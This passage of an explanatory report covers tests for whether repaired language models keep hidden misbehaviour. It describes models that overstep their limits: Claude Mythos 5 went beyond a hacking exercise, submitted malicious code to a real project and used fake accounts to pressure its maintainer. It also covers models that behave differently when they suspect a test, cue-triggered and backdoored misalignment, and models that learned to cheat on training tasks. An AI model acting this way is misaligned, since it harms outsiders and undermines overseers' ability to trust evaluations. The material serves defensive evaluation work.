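The researchers then tried to bring the cheating back by training the repaired models on either more examples of cheating or 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. The behaviour was often easy to reactivate after supervised fine-tuning, and PEARL prevented its return better in most settings. The exception was the Qwen model in the table, where the repair from supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's when the model was retrained on many cheating examples. In this experiment the cue was known, and the repair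 data could address it directly.

Retraining a repaired model on bad examples is a demanding test for hidden behaviour, but the results can mislead. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, points out that some tests of this kind put substantial new information into the model, so if the behaviour returns, the retraining may have taught it. Giving the same training to a model that never had the behaviour helps show whether the repaired model kept it or learned it again. If, for example, the repaired model starts cheating again after 50 examples and the clean model needs 2,000, the repaired model had kept something of the behaviour. If both need 2,000, the evidence suggests that the behaviour had been removed.

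### A model that suspects a test

All of these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which a recent incident gives reason to doubt. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had live internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

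Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs.

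They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
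| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for later Claude models may overstate the improvement in safety, because the later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

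Suppose two models each attack in 1% of test runs. The first attacks at that rate whether or not it suspects a test. The second suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. In real work that neither model suspects is a test, the second would attack ten times as often as the first.

Counting only the runs in which a model voiced no suspicion would help somewhat. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the runs that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways from those that do. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

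The comparison is also between successive models, which can differ in size, data and training method. Nobody repaired Mythos 5 in small steps and measured it before and after, so these figures are not evidence about restoration. They do suggest a risk for it, because safety training on prompts that look like tests could teach a model to recognize tests. Measured violations would then fall more than actual ones.

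### Four final checks

These findings suggest four additions to the ordinary tests, again using prompts that played no part in the repair.

The developer should first try prompts that resemble the suspect training data, because these take little effort to test. If the bad data was code, the developer can put ordinary test questions into code templates, ask for answers in a programming format, or mention that the user is a programmer. All of these raised misalignment in the repaired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The variations should go well beyond the original wording. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, both an instruction about role-play and an instruction never to take on unexpected characters had become cues for an unwanted persona.

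A test with no failures limits the failure rate only for the cues that the developer tried. By the 3/n bound, showing that the rate is below 0.5% for each of 20 cues takes 600 answers per cue, or 12,000 in all, without a failure. The developer may not think of every cue, and an attacker's code word may have no connection with any visible data. Even people who know the data well can miss a cue. Earlier research had treated a dataset of insecure code requested for teaching purposes as a harmless control, but one set of GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

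If anyone will use the model as an agent, the developer should also test it with tools on a long task. Mythos 5 answered correctly when questioned about an attack but carried it out anyway, so a chat test would have missed the problem. Safety training can also leave a model behaving safely in chat but not as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat prompts eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.

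Simulated tools with no internet access keep such a test from harming anyone. If the model had a real opportunity to misbehave and did not realise the tools were simulated, a low rate makes it unlikely that the model misbehaves often on similar tasks. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so its 0% rate is weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

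To look for suppression, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the restored model on harmless data and repeat all the tests at intervals. The data should include ordinary tasks that users are likely to train on, and examples in the opposite style to the repair data, such as short answers if the safety examples were long. The developer should test more than one learning rate, because the replication's results changed with it. If the bad behaviour stays away, the repair has survived that particular training, but it may not survive other data or a longer run. A planted trigger could also start working again unnoticed if the tests do not contain it.

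Bad behaviour that appears after such training may come from the training itself rather than have survived the repair, because a hundred harmless examples can remove refusals from a model that was never corrupted. The developer therefore also needs a comparison model without the suspect training, ideally a copy of the original trained on a clean version of the same data. Dubiński and colleagues used models trained on secure code for this purpose. Those models almost never misbehaved under prompts that made other models misbehave, so neither the prompts nor training on code in general could explain the difference.

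If the restored model and the comparison model fail equally often, the corruption probably didn't cause the failures. They still count as violations, since the original model may never have met the limits either. Before any training to cheat, Qwen3-4B followed the planted hint on about a fifth of the questions it could answer. The comparison also can't detect a trigger that both models inherited from pretraining. If a model has no clean ancestor, the nearest substitute is a similar model from another source, but then any difference between the two could have many causes.

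When one of these checks finds a cue, the developer can add prompts containing it to the safety data and run another round of fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* gives reason for caution here, because the model may learn to behave safely on the exact prompts it saw and keep the unsafe behaviour for others. The developer should therefore train on some variants of the cue and hold back the rest for testing. If the failure rate falls on the training variants but not on the others, the unsafe behaviour remains and is only triggered by a narrower cue.
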